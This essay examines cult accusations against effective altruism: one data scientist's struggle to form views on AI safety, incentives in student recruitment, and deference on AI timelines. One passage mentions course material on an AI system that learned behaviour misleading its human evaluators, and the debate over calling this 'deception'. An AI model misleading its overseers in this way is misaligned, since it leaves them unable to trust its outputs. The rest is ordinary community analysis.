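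The other three questions work better. An army punishes disobedience, but a soldier can usually think the war is a mistake and tell his friends so. He knew he was joining an army, and his officers answer to courts and a government. A start-up's founder may be overbearing, but investors can often remove him. The strict monastery is the hardest case, since open doubt about doctrine may well get a monk into trouble. It differs from the Moonies' workshops mainly in that a novice knows which church he is joining and has years to change his mind before he takes final vows. Deception about what people are joining, punishment of honest doubt and a leader who answers to nobody are therefore the most useful signs.

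Effective altruists have often applied such lists to their own movement. Those who do so on the EA Forum usually point out that people can come and go, that anyone can read and criticise the ideas online, and that no single leader demands obedience. They worry more about the concentration of funding and influence in a few organisations, and about small fringe groups such as Leverage Research and the Zizians. On LessWrong, *Notes on Brainwashing & ‘Cults’* cites Barker and others on the high rate at which people leave cults, and points out that cults would otherwise have taken over the world long ago.

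One Forum commenter argued that cults deliberately make leaving hard so that they can demand more from those who stay. He had not seen EA do this, but he thought that many members made leaving hard for themselves by living with, dating and working for other effective altruists. A member who does this and comes to doubt the case for AI risk could lose her home, her job and most of her friends by saying so, even if nobody has told her to keep quiet.

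## A data scientist who read the arguments and could not form a view

Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen, a data scientist who helped run EA Finland as a volunteer, worried about losing friends in this way. In spring 2022 she published *How I failed to form views on AI safety* on the EA Forum. She had a master's degree in computer science and had built machine-learning systems professionally for several years. She had also read two of the best-known books on AI risk and taken a course on it, but she still couldn't say whether she thought the risk was important.

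She knew few people who worked on AI safety professionally. Her picture of the field came from her local group, online reading, one virtual conference and the course. She reconstructed conversations from memory, some from several years earlier, and translated most of them from Finnish.

### Reasons not to decide

At university, Hyvärinen learned that people feared evil AI because they didn't realise it was only statistics and programming. Her professors stressed other dangers, such as biased data, surveillance and lost jobs. She found talk of doomsday funny or annoying. She once read that an astronomer had put the chance of AI destroying humanity at "0–10%", and objected that 0% and 10% are quite different. She had good reason to trust her professors, but she hadn't examined the opposing case. Newcomers can bring cached phrases into EA as well as pick them up there.

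The data scientist started going to the university's EA club meetups after a friend revived the club in 2018. The next year a philosophy student asked whether she had read *Superintelligence*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. She borrowed it from the library, got bored and gave up. At the next meetup she announced that she would worry about people misusing AI, for instance in military drones, rather than about futuristic superintelligence. This sounded intelligent, and she doesn't think anyone questioned it. She later admitted that she had done nothing about misuse, and that one danger doesn't rule out another.

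She then said that she couldn't have an opinion because she hadn't read enough. Looking back, she thinks she did this on purpose, so that she could like the rest of EA without facing the part that seemed weird. When that began to feel dishonest, she decided that she wasn't talented enough to work on AI risk anyway. An 80,000 Hours podcast persuaded her that the work required a doctorate from a particular group at a top university. Another student in her club heard the same passage and concluded that a motivated person didn't need a doctorate.

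For a while she also suspected that "AI" meant two different things. At work it needed training data and could do only limited things, while in EA it seemed to need only more computing power. If so, her skills were irrelevant. She gave up this theory when she saw an advertisement for an AI safety bootcamp that taught roughly what she did every day.

Finally, she tried to avoid the question by deciding that other catastrophes, such as a pandemic that starts in a laboratory, were much more likely. Then she noticed that she found these risks likely only in fields she knew nothing about. AI was the one risk she was qualified to check, and perhaps some biologists privately doubted the danger of pandemics just as she doubted the danger of AI.

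Other people were also relying on her by then. One member told Hyvärinen that they now took AI risk less seriously because she knew about AI and didn't seem to think it was important. This member was deferring to a sceptic who had avoided the question for about three years, whereas critics of EA usually describe newcomers deferring to believers. If the member had passed the opinion on, it could have started an information cascade towards doubt.

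### Two books and a course

In 2021 Hyvärinen finished *Superintelligence* and told a small group chat that parts of it were so weird that she now took AI risk "way less seriously". She was most bothered by a proposal to give an AI system acceptable values by having it approximate those of AI systems built by aliens elsewhere in a multiverse. As she read it, this would involve simulating all of physics, and Bostrom considered it easier to implement than the alternatives. One commenter suspected she had misread Bostrom and that he didn't mean anyone to run such a simulation. She did think the book explained well why the first solutions people suggest are not so easy to carry out.

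She much preferred *Human Compatible*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He wrote about present-day systems such as recommendation engines, described an AGI that was superhuman without being godlike, and used equations that "were actually math". The book convinced her that AI safety was not random nonsense, though she still thought it was very far from relevant to any method she knew.

Her friends kept recommending things to read, which often left her more confused, so eventually she asked what they had read before they were convinced. The most common answer was that they had always known AI risk was important and interesting, which was why they had started reading about it. She added in a comment that these friends had already expected AI to change the world, and got on board quickly once they heard that people were working on its dangers. If they remember correctly, they didn't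 get the belief from hearing the group repeat it, though people who absorb a view gradually may also feel that they always held it.

She then joined AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course run by EA Cambridge and a forerunner of BlueDot's courses. She asked for a group that included someone with industry experience, but didn't get one. She used the course's Slack channel to look for people who had worked on machine learning before they became interested in AI safety. Three such people replied, and all named *Superintelligence* as a deep influence. This surprised her, and she wondered whether the book was a good introduction after all. But people put off by the book were unlikely to be taking the course. A friend who researched algorithms had read both books, found *Superintelligence* "a bit nuts", and decided to stay out of "this AI business".

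### Speaking as someone else

After the course's group meetings, Hyvärinen felt relieved, as if she had got away with something. The relief made her realise that she no longer took part in these discussions as herself. She had been speaking in what she called a "me but AI safety compatible" mode.

In this mode she used the right slang, referred to things she had read, compared machine learning with animal learning, and talked about AI safety as something "we" should work on. She made relaxed assumptions about what future systems could do. She thought people in the field would like her more if she really were like this. What she learned in this mode changed only what she said in it, because she couldn't easily reach her own intuitions at the time. But she didn't want to give it up entirely, since enthusiasts might not want to deal with her uncertainty all the time.

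Her experience complicates the charge that newcomers repeat what they haven't examined. An outsider who heard her talk this way would probably have taken her for a convert, and might have blamed indoctrination, but she had read a lot and remained unpersuaded. Her experience also makes the obvious test, asking people for their reasons, less reliable, because people can learn to give reasons that don't persuade them.

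Encouraging doubt doesn't automatically solve this. Oliver Sourbut, a former facilitator on the course, wrote in the comments that he deliberately took a sceptical approach to all the material and that his group had responded well. Hyvärinen replied that everyone she had talked to about AI safety favoured critical thinking, including her own facilitator. But a participant can perform scepticism because the group expects it, raising respectable objections before arriving at the usual conclusion. A facilitator who doesn't know the participant can't tell this from real confusion. The format didn't help either, because five people discussed five texts in an hour and a half, which gave each person about three minutes per text.

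She suggested a remedy from her first year of mathematics. One professor had noticed that students who were completely lost asked nothing, because they didn't understand enough to ask a good question. He told them that "I did not understand anything" counted as a valid question. This helped somewhat, though she still often kept quiet.

### Links and undefined terms

When Hyvärinen disagreed with a friend, the friend would often send a link that was supposed to explain the point better. It rarely addressed what confused her. If she said she had already read it, the friend might give up and say it was fine to have different views, and she still wouldn't know why the friend had found it convincing. She guessed that some people sent links to save time and others because they feared saying something wrong. One commenter apologised for being "another frustrating person sending you links" and sent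 her one of his own posts. She read it, was mostly unmoved, and asked what she was supposed to do next.

Technical terms caused similar trouble. When she asked enthusiasts to clarify one, they sometimes realized they weren't sure what it meant. She also objected to the course curriculum's description of an AI system that had learned to "deceive" the people evaluating it. She said the evaluators had simply been bad at labelling images, and that the word suggested the system had misled them on purpose, which is a separate worry in AI safety. Richard Ngo, who designed the course, agreed that the word was ambiguous. He changed the text to say that the system had learned behaviour which misled the evaluator, and added that deliberate deception was probably beyond current systems.

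Ngo didn't find either book very persuasive. He first guessed that Hyvärinen remained unconvinced largely because she was unusually rigorous, and he thought some of the people who cared most about AI risk were less rigorous than he would be. To his credit, he didn't treat her doubt as a failure to understand. But rigour can't be the whole explanation, because she says she had spent years avoiding the question.

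### Fear of the answer

Hyvärinen thought her motives pushed her towards believing in AI risk. The field had funding, people she admired worked in it, and it needed skills she already had. She wrote that she would have been better off emotionally if she could press a button that convinced her.

The opposite conclusion frightened her. If almost everyone in EA was wrong to make AI risk a priority, then something had to be wrong with how the movement made decisions, and she would have to doubt its other conclusions too. She would have to hide her opinion in every conversation or risk losing the other person's cooperation. She might have to leave EA, which she liked. So she put off making up her mind. Someone in that position may look open-minded while protecting a belief, or at least her membership of a group that holds it.

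She also feared that her friends would think badly of her, so she asked whether they would still be her friends if she decided that she didn't know, didn't want to spend more time finding out, and would assume that AI safety wasn't important. After talking for a few hours, they said yes, and that they would still want her in the group, at least unless she actively worked against AI safety. She concluded that the demand for a coherent opinion came mainly from herself. Nanda felt that demand too, and recalls in *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety* that being told to form an inside view almost made him give up on entering the field.

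### The views she did have

Hyvärinen had made more progress than her title suggests, because she had formed an inside view on one premise of the argument. Her university's most popular online course covered a thought experiment in which a superintelligent system, told to make paper clips, turns the Earth into a paper-clip factory. The course's answer was that such a system would be clever enough to know that nobody wanted this. She would once have half accepted that answer, but now she thought it was wrong, because a system that is very good at pursuing some other goal doesn't pick up human values as a by-product.

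A commenter, Otto Barten, asked for her estimates on three others. The last column shows the result of multiplying each person's numbers.

| | AGI within 100 years | AGI leads to superintelligence | Superintelligence destroys humanity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barten | 50% | 70% | 40% | 14% |
| Hyvärinen | 1% | 99% | 80% | 0.8% |

She was more pessimistic than Barten about everything that would follow AGI. If she had accepted his 50% for the first step and kept her other two figures, her total would have been about 40%, nearly three times his. They disagreed almost entirely about whether anyone could build AGI in the next century.

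Barten asked why she thought it so unlikely, and she cited the lack of training data. Her example was an automatic doctor, which would need to know how a healthy joint feels when it moves, and nobody records that. Barten replied that a generally intelligent system could collect the data itself, as a human student would. She agreed that her example wasn't great and said she would have to think about where her intuition came from. In a later reply, in *All of Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen's Comments + Replies*, she told him that her opinions kept changing and that this seemed like a good thing in her case. Barten had admitted that his own numbers were "not based on much". Still, the exchange showed where they disagreed and led her to question one of her reasons, which the links hadn't done.

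Some of the believers who replied were no surer of their reasons than she was. One commenter, Caleb, had accepted the arguments in *Superintelligence* almost at once. The more he learned, the less he felt he had principled views of his own, and he now mostly deferred to the average opinion of people in EA he respected. He suggested that he and Hyvärinen might have started from different intuitions. If he was right, sending each other more reading would not have changed either one's mind.

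### Permission not to know

Geoffrey Irving, who worked on AGI safety, advised her to work on something else. He said there were plenty of other important things to do and that, as an organiser, she could honestly say she had thought about AI risk a fair amount without reaching a conclusion. She could also say, if she liked, that a senior AGI safety person had "given me permission to not have a view".

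Another commenter said that this sounded cultish, and asked why anyone would need a senior person's permission to think or feel anything. Irving said he had meant it as a joke that Hyvärinen could use if someone asked why she wasn't deferring to others, and agreed that it read badly. She had already thanked him with a wink and turned the advice down, because she still wanted to understand at least one existential risk in detail. The joke still depends on the possibility that somebody might challenge an organiser for not deferring.

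Some members wanted her to continue for the movement's sake. One argued that if she did, she would find either assumptions that AI safety people had not stated or flaws in their case, and that either would be valuable.

### Pressure without coercion

By the five-part test in the previous section, her experience looks very little like that of a Unification Church member. Nobody controlled whom she saw, and her colleagues and former teachers didn't share the movement's worries about AI. She borrowed *Superintelligence* from a public library. No leader demanded her agreement. If she had left, she would have kept her job and, from what her friends told her, probably their friendship too.

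She says that in her first years she got most of her information from monthly meetups and didn't know how many leading figures in EA took AI risk seriously. If she had known, she might have decided that EA wasn't for her. But one of the first members she spoke to had told her that people in EA had mixed feelings about AI, so the omission looks accidental, unlike the deliberate deception by Moonies who hid the name of their church.

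She had feared that readers would get angry about her doubts or refuse to work with her later, but she mostly didn't suffer for expressing them. Her post won first prize in a community-builder competition that the EA Infrastructure Fund paid for, according to *Community Builder Writing Contest*. In the comments she wrote that she felt welcome enough to post such a story, while also feeling "this pressure to conform". However, her post expressed confusion rather than opposition, and her friends' one condition, that she not work against AI safety, suggests that an open opponent might have had a harder time.

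One person's account can show that these pressures exist and how they work, but not how common they are. Several commenters recognised their own experience in hers, but people who didn't had less reason to reply. Interviewing more members might not settle the question either. Hyvärinen later remarked that when a master's student interviewed people from EA Helsinki for a thesis, the members may have listed only serious-sounding activities such as donating and planning their careers. Members asked about AI could easily present the "AI safety compatible" version of themselves.

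Hyvärinen stayed involved in EA. By May 2024 her posts on the Forum covered local groups, guilt, mental health advice and the history of EA Finland, but she doesn't appear to have written a second post about her views on AI safety. In March 2026 her profile still described her as "confused about AI safety", though she may not have updated it.

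## University groups: recruitment targets, retreats and dissent

Hyvärinen helped run EA Finland without pay. By spring 2022, EA funders were paying students at some leading universities to run groups, which gave newcomers free books, pizza and career advice. Keen students could go on a retreat or fly to a conference at the movement's expense. Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy and, briefly, from Sam Bankman-Fried. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed that November, and he was later convicted of fraud.

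Organisers needed little experience with EA. CEA ran a programme for new groups and asked that at least one organiser in each had spent 25 hours on EA ideas, roughly what an introductory course takes. Some students were running a group within months of first hearing of EA.

### Counting highly engaged members

Theo Hawking (2022), in *Bad omens in current community building*, argued that student groups were driving away many of the people EA most needed. Hawking had known about EA for years but avoided the group at university because it seemed to be trying too hard. The group offered new students a walk with a committee member who would explain EA and give career advice, which reminded Hawking of student religious groups. Other students said EA wanted to trick people into signing away their future income. Hawking later picked up some of the ideas from older effective altruists who never tried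 to convert anyone.

Hawking blamed the way the movement measured success. EA leaders wanted more talented people, so they encouraged groups to produce "highly engaged EAs". An organiser can easily see that a student has started going to conferences and planning her career around EA, but will find it much harder to see that a future civil servant who came to one talk now takes pandemics more seriously.

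Counting the first kind of student and ignoring the second is subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people aim for it. Hawking thought the people who set the strategy had pictured a larger movement that also reasoned well. By the time the message reached a second-year student, it had become an instruction to make other people enthusiastic and have more highly engaged members by the end of the year.

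Some organisers therefore behaved like salespeople. They introduced EA by reading from prepared scripts and recorded details of private conversations in a contacts database without asking. One organiser told Hawking that they would "kind of want to" play a series of moves that would turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher.

Hawking also explained how this could lead students to repeat claims about AI. If students feel they will get respect and friends only by saying that AI safety seems like a big deal, some will say it for that reason. They only have to notice which remarks make the organisers want to talk to them again, so this can happen without anyone deceiving them or even mentioning AI much.

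### Alice and Bob

Hawking invented two students attending their first session to show who would leave. Alice has met communists, the alt-right and cryptocurrency enthusiasts, and is used to losing arguments to people who are better prepared. She suspends judgement and questions some of the assumptions. The facilitators thank her but don't really answer, and they keep building on the same assumptions, so she is unimpressed. Bob doesn't know what to do with his life and secretly wants someone to tell him. The arguments amaze him, and he wouldn't know how to tell if they were wrong.

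An organiser who has a free hour and needs ten more highly engaged members will probably spend that hour with Bob. That may be sensible on the day, but if most organisers do the same, the movement gradually fills with people who agree quickly. Hawking had a friend at another university whose experience was much like Alice's.

The effect compounds because some recruits become recruiters. Suppose an organiser produces ten highly engaged members a year, two of whom start organising in the same way. If nobody quits, there will be 27 such organisers in the fourth year, and they will recruit 270 people that year. If a more patient organiser produces five members a year, one of whom follows her example, there will be eight organisers in the fourth year, and they will recruit 40. The first approach brings in twice as many people in the first year and almost seven times as many in the fourth.

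The organisers may never learn what they are losing, because people who walk away rarely explain why. Another of Hawking's friends went to one introductory talk and decided she couldn't half-join. She now works in one of the careers that 80,000 Hours rates most highly. Hawking suggested offering pizza to people who dropped out of a course in return for their honest opinion, and asking friends outside EA whether a planned activity seemed creepy.

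Someone who had organised in Cambridge since 2015 replied that the cult accusation came up all the time. At that year's freshers' fair, the organiser's colleagues on a nearby stall overheard about ten groups of three calling EA a cult after leaving its table. They were only 1–2% of the 2,000 to 3,000 people who had passed through. Two outsiders told the organiser that the free books, all by long-standing members, felt like doctrine. In 2018 someone in London had compared them to free Bibles. A Boston organiser lends books instead, which suggests to readers that they won't need to keep consulting them.

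Another commenter didn't think a few sarcastic teenagers were a reason to change much, and pointed out that Alice and Bob were speculation. One could just as easily imagine a sceptic who joins EA and an aimless believer who joins the society at the next table. The objection is fair, because Hawking had four friends' stories and one personal one, and didn't count the sceptics who had stayed.

James, from the Global Challenges Project, which ran workshops for students, agreed with all of Hawking's specific advice but doubted Hawking's explanation. He had found most groups small and somewhat chaotic, with leaders who could spare a few hours a week around their degrees. The leaders talked to people who already agreed because that was easier, and he hadn't noticed them trying very hard to raise CEA's "kinda vague" count of engaged members. If he was right, dropping the target would do little for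 Alice, and organisers would mainly need more time and patience. He admitted that he had argued badly with people when he was new, because the conclusions seemed obvious to him.

### Having to explain why not AI

Around the same time, someone who ran EA events in San Francisco noticed that recent graduates introduced themselves by saying why they were or weren't working on AI. The organiser published a post telling students that they didn't have to go into AI or justify themselves. The organiser argued that EA also needed people who understood farming, manufacturing and supply chains.

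The organiser, who had written the post to relieve pressure on students, admitted in the comments to holding a stronger opinion, that enough people were probably working on AI already. The organiser had left this out for fear of downvotes. Another organiser commented that they were wary of passing on arguments about AI risk to newcomers without understanding all of those arguments.

One commenter thought that every effective altruist should either work on AI safety or have a good reason not to, and that finding the arguments unconvincing wasn't enough. If the arguments were wrong, the commenter reasoned, the movement was wasting a great deal of money, and the doubter should write down the flaws for others to act on. This treats doubt as valuable, but it expects much more work from a student who doubts the arguments than from one who accepts them. Others disagreed. One said they had only recently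 met anyone who felt the need to explain not going into AI, so the habit was probably stronger in some places than in others.

### From newcomer to president

Dave Banerjee's *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023) is the clearest first-hand account of someone adopting a belief about AI because everyone around him held it. Banerjee had heard that Columbia University's EA club was a cult, but he was curious and took its eight-week introductory course. Three months after getting involved, he attended an EA Global conference in San Francisco and then a retreat for longtermist community builders.

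At the retreat he felt lost. People kept discussing ideas he had never heard of, and he nodded and occasionally said "that makes sense". He knew he shouldn't change his mind much after any single conversation, but almost everyone told him that AI safety was the most important cause, and he went home believing it. Soon afterwards he became president of the Columbia group.

Several months later he reread some criticisms of EA, including Hawking's, and decided he had been duped. He had noticed by then that people at EA events approved when he said he cared about AI safety and never asked him why, but when he stopped saying it, he had to explain himself. He wished experienced members would ask newcomers for their reasons more often, even if some newcomers changed their minds as a result.

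Banerjee thought that retreats make people more likely to accept bad arguments, because a newcomer is in a strange place, wants people to like her, and hears confident claims for days without time to look up the other side. But he had also run a retreat for new members from four universities, and convinced none of them to take EA seriously. That suggests that who attended mattered more than the setting. The people he met in San Francisco had come to a retreat for longtermists, so their agreement was weak evidence that they were right.

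He wrote that the college groups he knew best, including Columbia's, seemed to be factories for people who care about existential risk. In a summary he admitted was exaggerated, he described the introductory course as three weeks on effective charities and animals, followed by three on extinction, longtermism and AI. In the seventh week, he wrote, facilitators asked participants what they thought but might lecture anyone who criticised EA, and in the eighth they told participants to go to conferences and retreats.

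In the last week of a course he led, Banerjee asked the five participants to name the world's most pressing problem. One said climate change, two said global health, and two said AI safety, though neither had a background in AI. He urged those two to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced courses, but didn't follow up with the other three. If the other three had then left, the group would have looked unanimous about AI, even though none of them had changed their minds.

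Banerjee resigned after a year as president. He wrote in a more aggressive tone than he had intended, and he suspected that he was overestimating how much facilitators influence people. He thought that most of those who became highly engaged had already held similar views.

Several commenters questioned how Banerjee judged his students. One said that two out of five was weak evidence of groupthink, and that he should have checked whether the students could explain their reasons in their own words or only repeat phrases they had heard. Another asked whether a student also needed a background in climate science before choosing climate change as a cause. Banerjee had argued that popular causes need less defence, but the commenter replied that this just meant deferring to society instead of to EA.

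Jessica McCurdy, who led CEA's university groups team, shared his worry about how students formed their views. She said that CEA's most common reason for refusing to support a group was that its organisers agreed with EA ideas without understanding the arguments. Her team checked for this in interviews by raising counter-arguments, though some people got through who shouldn't have. She defended retreats as a rare chance to think about big questions, and advised people to stay part of other communities they could go back to.

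Another commenter had worked with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), whose workshops deliberately used the same kind of intense atmosphere to make people more open to changing their minds. Many CFAR staff were convinced that existential risk was urgent, but in the commenter's experience they taught only methods of thinking and never applied them to AI safety. The commenter became less willing to support student recruitment in its current form after hearing that EA retreats used that atmosphere to promote a cause.

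Money was another complaint. Banerjee called his own pay "outrageous" and said it hadn't made him work harder. McCurdy replied that she had needed part-time jobs at university, and that being paid had let her spend that time on her group instead. A former organiser elsewhere was quite sure they could have got CEA funding by falsely claiming to prioritise AI safety, but had refused to lie. Another commenter thought the subtler and more common danger was that organisers paid to promote AI safety may come to believe in it to avoid feeling like hypocrites.

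### A former member on recruitment

mathbabe's *An interview with someone who left Effective Altruism* (2024) describes the same system from a neighbouring organisation. The anonymous interviewee had studied philosophy at the University of St Andrews and then spent almost two years at One for the World, a charity that asks students to pledge at least 1% of their future income. The job included studying the advice that CEA gave its student leaders. The interviewee found it "terrifying how intensely strategic they were" and said that students got "completely indoctrinated". The career advice also seemed narrow, with a few causes and a few types of job in each.

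James's description of chaotic groups doesn't necessarily contradict this, because an organisation can send detailed plans to students who are too busy to follow them. The interviewee also admired GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and had met many people who were in EA for good reasons. When pressed on what made EA like a cult, the interviewee described how many parts of life it covers, from diet to donations, and how deliberately it recruits. The interviewee did not mention anyone stopping members from leaving.

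The interviewee also saw some students without strong commitment sign One for the World's pledge, then cancel a year or two after graduation when they noticed the money leaving their accounts. CEA's groups won over fewer people, but those people might rearrange their whole careers.

### How many newcomers stay

In 2025, for every hundred people who took a first step into EA through a CEA programme, about 17 engaged more than once and about eight had begun to take substantial action. Barker found that for every hundred people who attended the Unification Church's workshops, ten joined and four were full-time members two years later.

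The two sets of numbers measure different things, although they look similar. Barker followed the same people over time, whereas CEA counted everyone active in a single year, so some of its eight may have taken their first step long before. Barker's guests had already agreed to give up a weekend, while a first step into EA may take only an evening. A full-time Moonie had left her career and moved into a church community, but someone can take substantial action in EA and still live at home with her family.

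People who are already committed to EA seem to leave slowly. A Forum commenter recalled in 2026 that Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, had estimated in about 2017 that around 2% of early members left each year. At that rate, 96% would remain after two years, compared with about 40% of Barker's joiners. But Todd's estimate, if the commenter remembered it correctly, was for established members, while Barker started counting in a recruit's first weeks, when people are most likely to leave.

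In the 2024 EA Survey, newer and longer-standing members said they were about equally likely to stay, though the longer-standing members were less satisfied. The survey mostly missed people who had already left. To compare EA with Barker's workshops properly, someone would have to list everyone who attended the first session of a term's introductory courses and check two years later who was still involved.

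### What changed after the boom

CEA stopped paying organisers through its Campus Specialist programme. *CEA is discontinuing its focus university programming* directed them to new fellowships at Open Philanthropy, so students could still get paid for recruiting, but by a different organisation. By August 2023, CEA gave its own smaller stipends only to organisers who asked, and was considering ending those stipends.

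The Centre for Effective Altruism's university team continued to run retreats and a three-week mentoring programme for organisers in 2023/24, according to a summary of the centre's review of that year. The team also set up a separate organisation to support AI safety groups. One commenter on Banerjee's post had recommended such a separation in 2023, fearing that AI safety would otherwise "end up eating EA". Another worried that people with different priorities would stop talking to each other if they were separated.

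It is less clear how well introductory courses now cover the case against AI risk, because Banerjee's description dates from 2023 and local organisers can choose their own readings. Good material is available, such as the philosopher David Thorstad's detailed criticisms of arguments about existential risk, which commenters on Banerjee's post recommended. McCurdy's reply focused on choosing organisers who knew the counter-arguments. That helps newcomers only if their organiser raises those arguments, but a reading list that included sceptics would introduce them either way.

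### The 2026 dispute over growth

CEA now describes its approach as "principles-first", meaning that it promotes the general aim of doing the most good rather than a particular cause. It also wants EA to grow, and in its strategy it calls growth "Community Building 101". hbesceli (2026) argued in *My disagreements with CEA’s approach to stewarding EA* that these two aims conflict. He had worked on CEA's groups team from 2016 to 2021 and then, until March 2026, at a fund that supports EA projects.

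From 2018 to 2021 he managed CEA's grants to community builders, and judged groups mainly by whether their members got jobs that might do a lot of good. He now considers this a mistake. Organisers often gave members career advice, and their own funding could depend on what the members decided. He compared this to a university careers adviser whose job depends on students entering certain professions. He thought funders still commonly judged groups this way, though he wasn't sure.

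This is better evidence for Hawking's explanation than Hawking had, because it comes from the person who set the incentive. It doesn't show how organisers responded, which hbesceli said was hard to tell. His claim that EA is "dying" as an open inquiry has weaker support. It depends largely on long-standing members he knows, none of whom belongs to a local group, and on a Twitter poll in which 70% of respondents called EA an ideology.

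McCurdy, by then in charge of growth at CEA, replied that an open question "that never gets acted on doesn't help anyone". She wrote that CEA needed some way to tell whether people were acting, though any measure could distort behaviour, and she asked for evidence of where its work was doing harm. Richard Chappell, who shared some of the concerns, pointed out that if EA does a lot of good, failing to grow also means that much good goes undone.

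Tristan Katz compared organisers to science teachers, who explain how greenhouse gases warm the planet while encouraging students to ask questions. In Switzerland, where he lives, organisers offer EA's usual answers only as options to consider. When Euan McLean asked whether EA should be as confident in its answers as a biology teacher is about cells, Katz said no and suggested economics as a closer comparison. Another commenter objected that many economists strongly dispute the arguments for AI doom. The comparison with science teachers is also weakened by the fact that their funding doesn't usually depend on their students becoming scientists.

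Félix Dorn, who works in communications, saw no point in giving newcomers a full account of EA's faults at the start, because they want to know whether it can help them do good. Most organisations advertise themselves this way, and it is far milder than hiding a group's name. But a newcomer may then hear the best objections only after she has made friends and plans that depend on whether those objections are right.

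Other commenters suggested different ways to run groups. Gemma, a volunteer organiser, wanted to measure how confidently members could explain their reasoning to friends and family outside EA. That would reward organisers whose members understand what they say. A Quaker commenter said that Quakers pay administrators to handle practical work and leave the spiritual side to volunteers. If EA groups did the same, nobody's salary would depend on what members came to believe.

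### The revived club at Pennsylvania

By 2024, all the former organisers of the University of Pennsylvania's EA club had graduated or taken leave to work on AI safety. When Hazem Hassan arrived at the university and joined the club's online chat, he found nobody there. *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time*, an April 2026 feature in the student magazine *34th Street*, describes how he restarted the club. He began the first meeting by talking about charity, explaining that the price of training one guide dog could pay for surgery to save 2,000 people from blindness.

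Hassan had discovered EA at school in Egypt, so the club hadn't recruited him. He was considering a career in AI safety, partly because of a study in which, according to the magazine, even sceptical forecasters gave a 7.6% chance of disaster from AI by 2100. He compared it to a guessing game with numbers from one to 13, in which a match kills half of humanity. Hassan could give a source and a reason for his belief, which is more than a cached phrase. But he left out part of the forecast, which, as the magazine reports it, also covered a future in which most people survive but average happiness falls very low.

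He still sees recruitment much as organisers did in 2022. He told 34th Street Magazine that leading a club multiplies his impact because he can convince others to do good too, though he also wants the club to be fun. When he asked for advice on the Forum, someone replied that the club could create "value-aligned, high-agency kids". Crystal Lin, a former co-president of the University of Toronto's club, received money and mentors from CEA and found the mentors "proselytize–y". She thought EA was intellectually interesting but quit because she didn't like feeling instrumental.

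Some students now meet these ideas before university. In 2022 the Atlas Fellowship chose 100 teenagers from more than 4,000 applicants for a summer programme in Berkeley, with scholarships of up to $50,000. One of them, Evan Osgood, became convinced that AI posed a serious danger after researchers gave a presentation there, and he now does AI safety research at Pennsylvania. Samuel Ratnam, another Atlas fellow, also attended a programme called Non-Trivial. He still thinks the danger is real, but he said the programme's worksheets felt as if they "indoctrinate you into an ideology", and that when he returned as a facilitator he tried to win others over to AI safety.

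Arguing with newcomers can also put pressure on them. On the last night of Atlas, an instructor took a student away from a party to test her feminist beliefs. He suggested that biological differences might explain why men did better in EA, set a timer, and said she could leave when it rang. By then she was crying, but she stayed because she felt she had to answer him. Hassan told the magazine that EA should be willing to discuss any idea if the speaker has evidence and is acting in good faith. The student doubted that the men who kept challenging her wanted the truth, and afterwards she limited her contact with EA.

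Brian Berkey, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's business school, has more freedom to disagree than a first-year student with the same doubts, who would have to raise them with the people who run her course and recommend her for conferences. He has written about EA for years and donates to GiveDirectly, a charity that serves people in extreme poverty. He thinks the extra attention to existential risks is right but rejects the moral theory behind longtermism, and he worries that EA will shrink to a small group of people concerned about AI.

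## AI timelines: who believed whom

People in EA and AI safety often ask one another about their "timelines", their estimates of when AGI or something close to it will arrive. The answers affect what they do. A student who expects AGI in five years may leave university to work on AI safety, while one who expects it in forty has time for a doctorate. Hardly anyone can work out a date alone. *Forming Inside Views on AI Safety (Without Stress!)*, a talk for people entering the field, lists economics, AI hardware, international relations, technology financing, deep learning and politics among the relevant subjects, and concludes that nobody can avoid deferring to others altogether.

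In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Sam Clarke (2022) suspected that only a small fraction of the people who quote an AI timeline have formed an independent impression. The rest may treat each other's timelines as new evidence when all of them come from, say, the same ten people. Clarke worried that hearing the same views repeatedly would lead the community to think it had largely worked out the question.

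The commenter Evan Gaensbauer had seen something like this in 2018. More than a dozen people told him that AI would very soon reach a certain threshold. When he asked why, they said that a lot of smart people they trusted believed it. He questioned a couple of them further and traced the belief to one man, Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind. About a year later, Hassabis turned out to be right. But Gaensbauer had heard the same opinion more than a dozen times, and almost nobody could or would explain the reasoning behind it.

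### Whom people named

In October 2022, Clarke asked users of the EA Forum and LessWrong whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines. Anyone could respond, and 91 people did. Clarke (2023) reported in *Deference on AI timelines* that two answers came up at least twice as often as any other: Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, and the respondent's own inside view.

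Daniel Kokotajlo (an AI forecaster), Paul Christiano (an AI safety researcher), Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky (a co-founder of Open Philanthropy) came next. Each came up roughly twice as often as anyone ranked below the four. Clarke also tried a weighted score, with three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third. This changed the order slightly but not the overall pattern.

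Cotra owed her position to her 2020 report, which estimated how much computing power was needed to match the human brain and when developers could afford it. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives her results as a 10% chance of "transformative AI" by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Open Philanthropy called the report informal, but it was 169 pages long and seemed likely to affect millions of dollars in funding.

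People who wanted Open Philanthropy funding had a reason to learn Cotra's views whether or not they shared them. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a writer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, recalls Open Philanthropy staff saying in person that Cotra's and Carlsmith's views were representative and that MIRI should expect funding decisions to rest on roughly those views. Others have objected that these were never official positions and that some staff disagreed with them.

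The answers were more concentrated than the list of names suggests. Clarke put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the report itself in one cluster because their views depended on similar assumptions or arguments. Clarke also suspected that some of the less popular people on the list deferred to people in the main clusters. If so, a respondent who named one of them may have been following Cotra indirectly.

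Even so, Clarke had expected less variety and fewer people claiming an inside view. Perhaps people with inside views were more eager to respond, since it is "cool to say you have inside views". Another Forum member thought the results might show only whom people claim to defer to, even in an anonymous survey, because it is uncomfortable to admit having no view of one's own. Respondents also had to decide for themselves how much checking turns deference into an independent impression. The 91 volunteers are probably not representative of Forum users, let alone of everyone who bases decisions on timelines.

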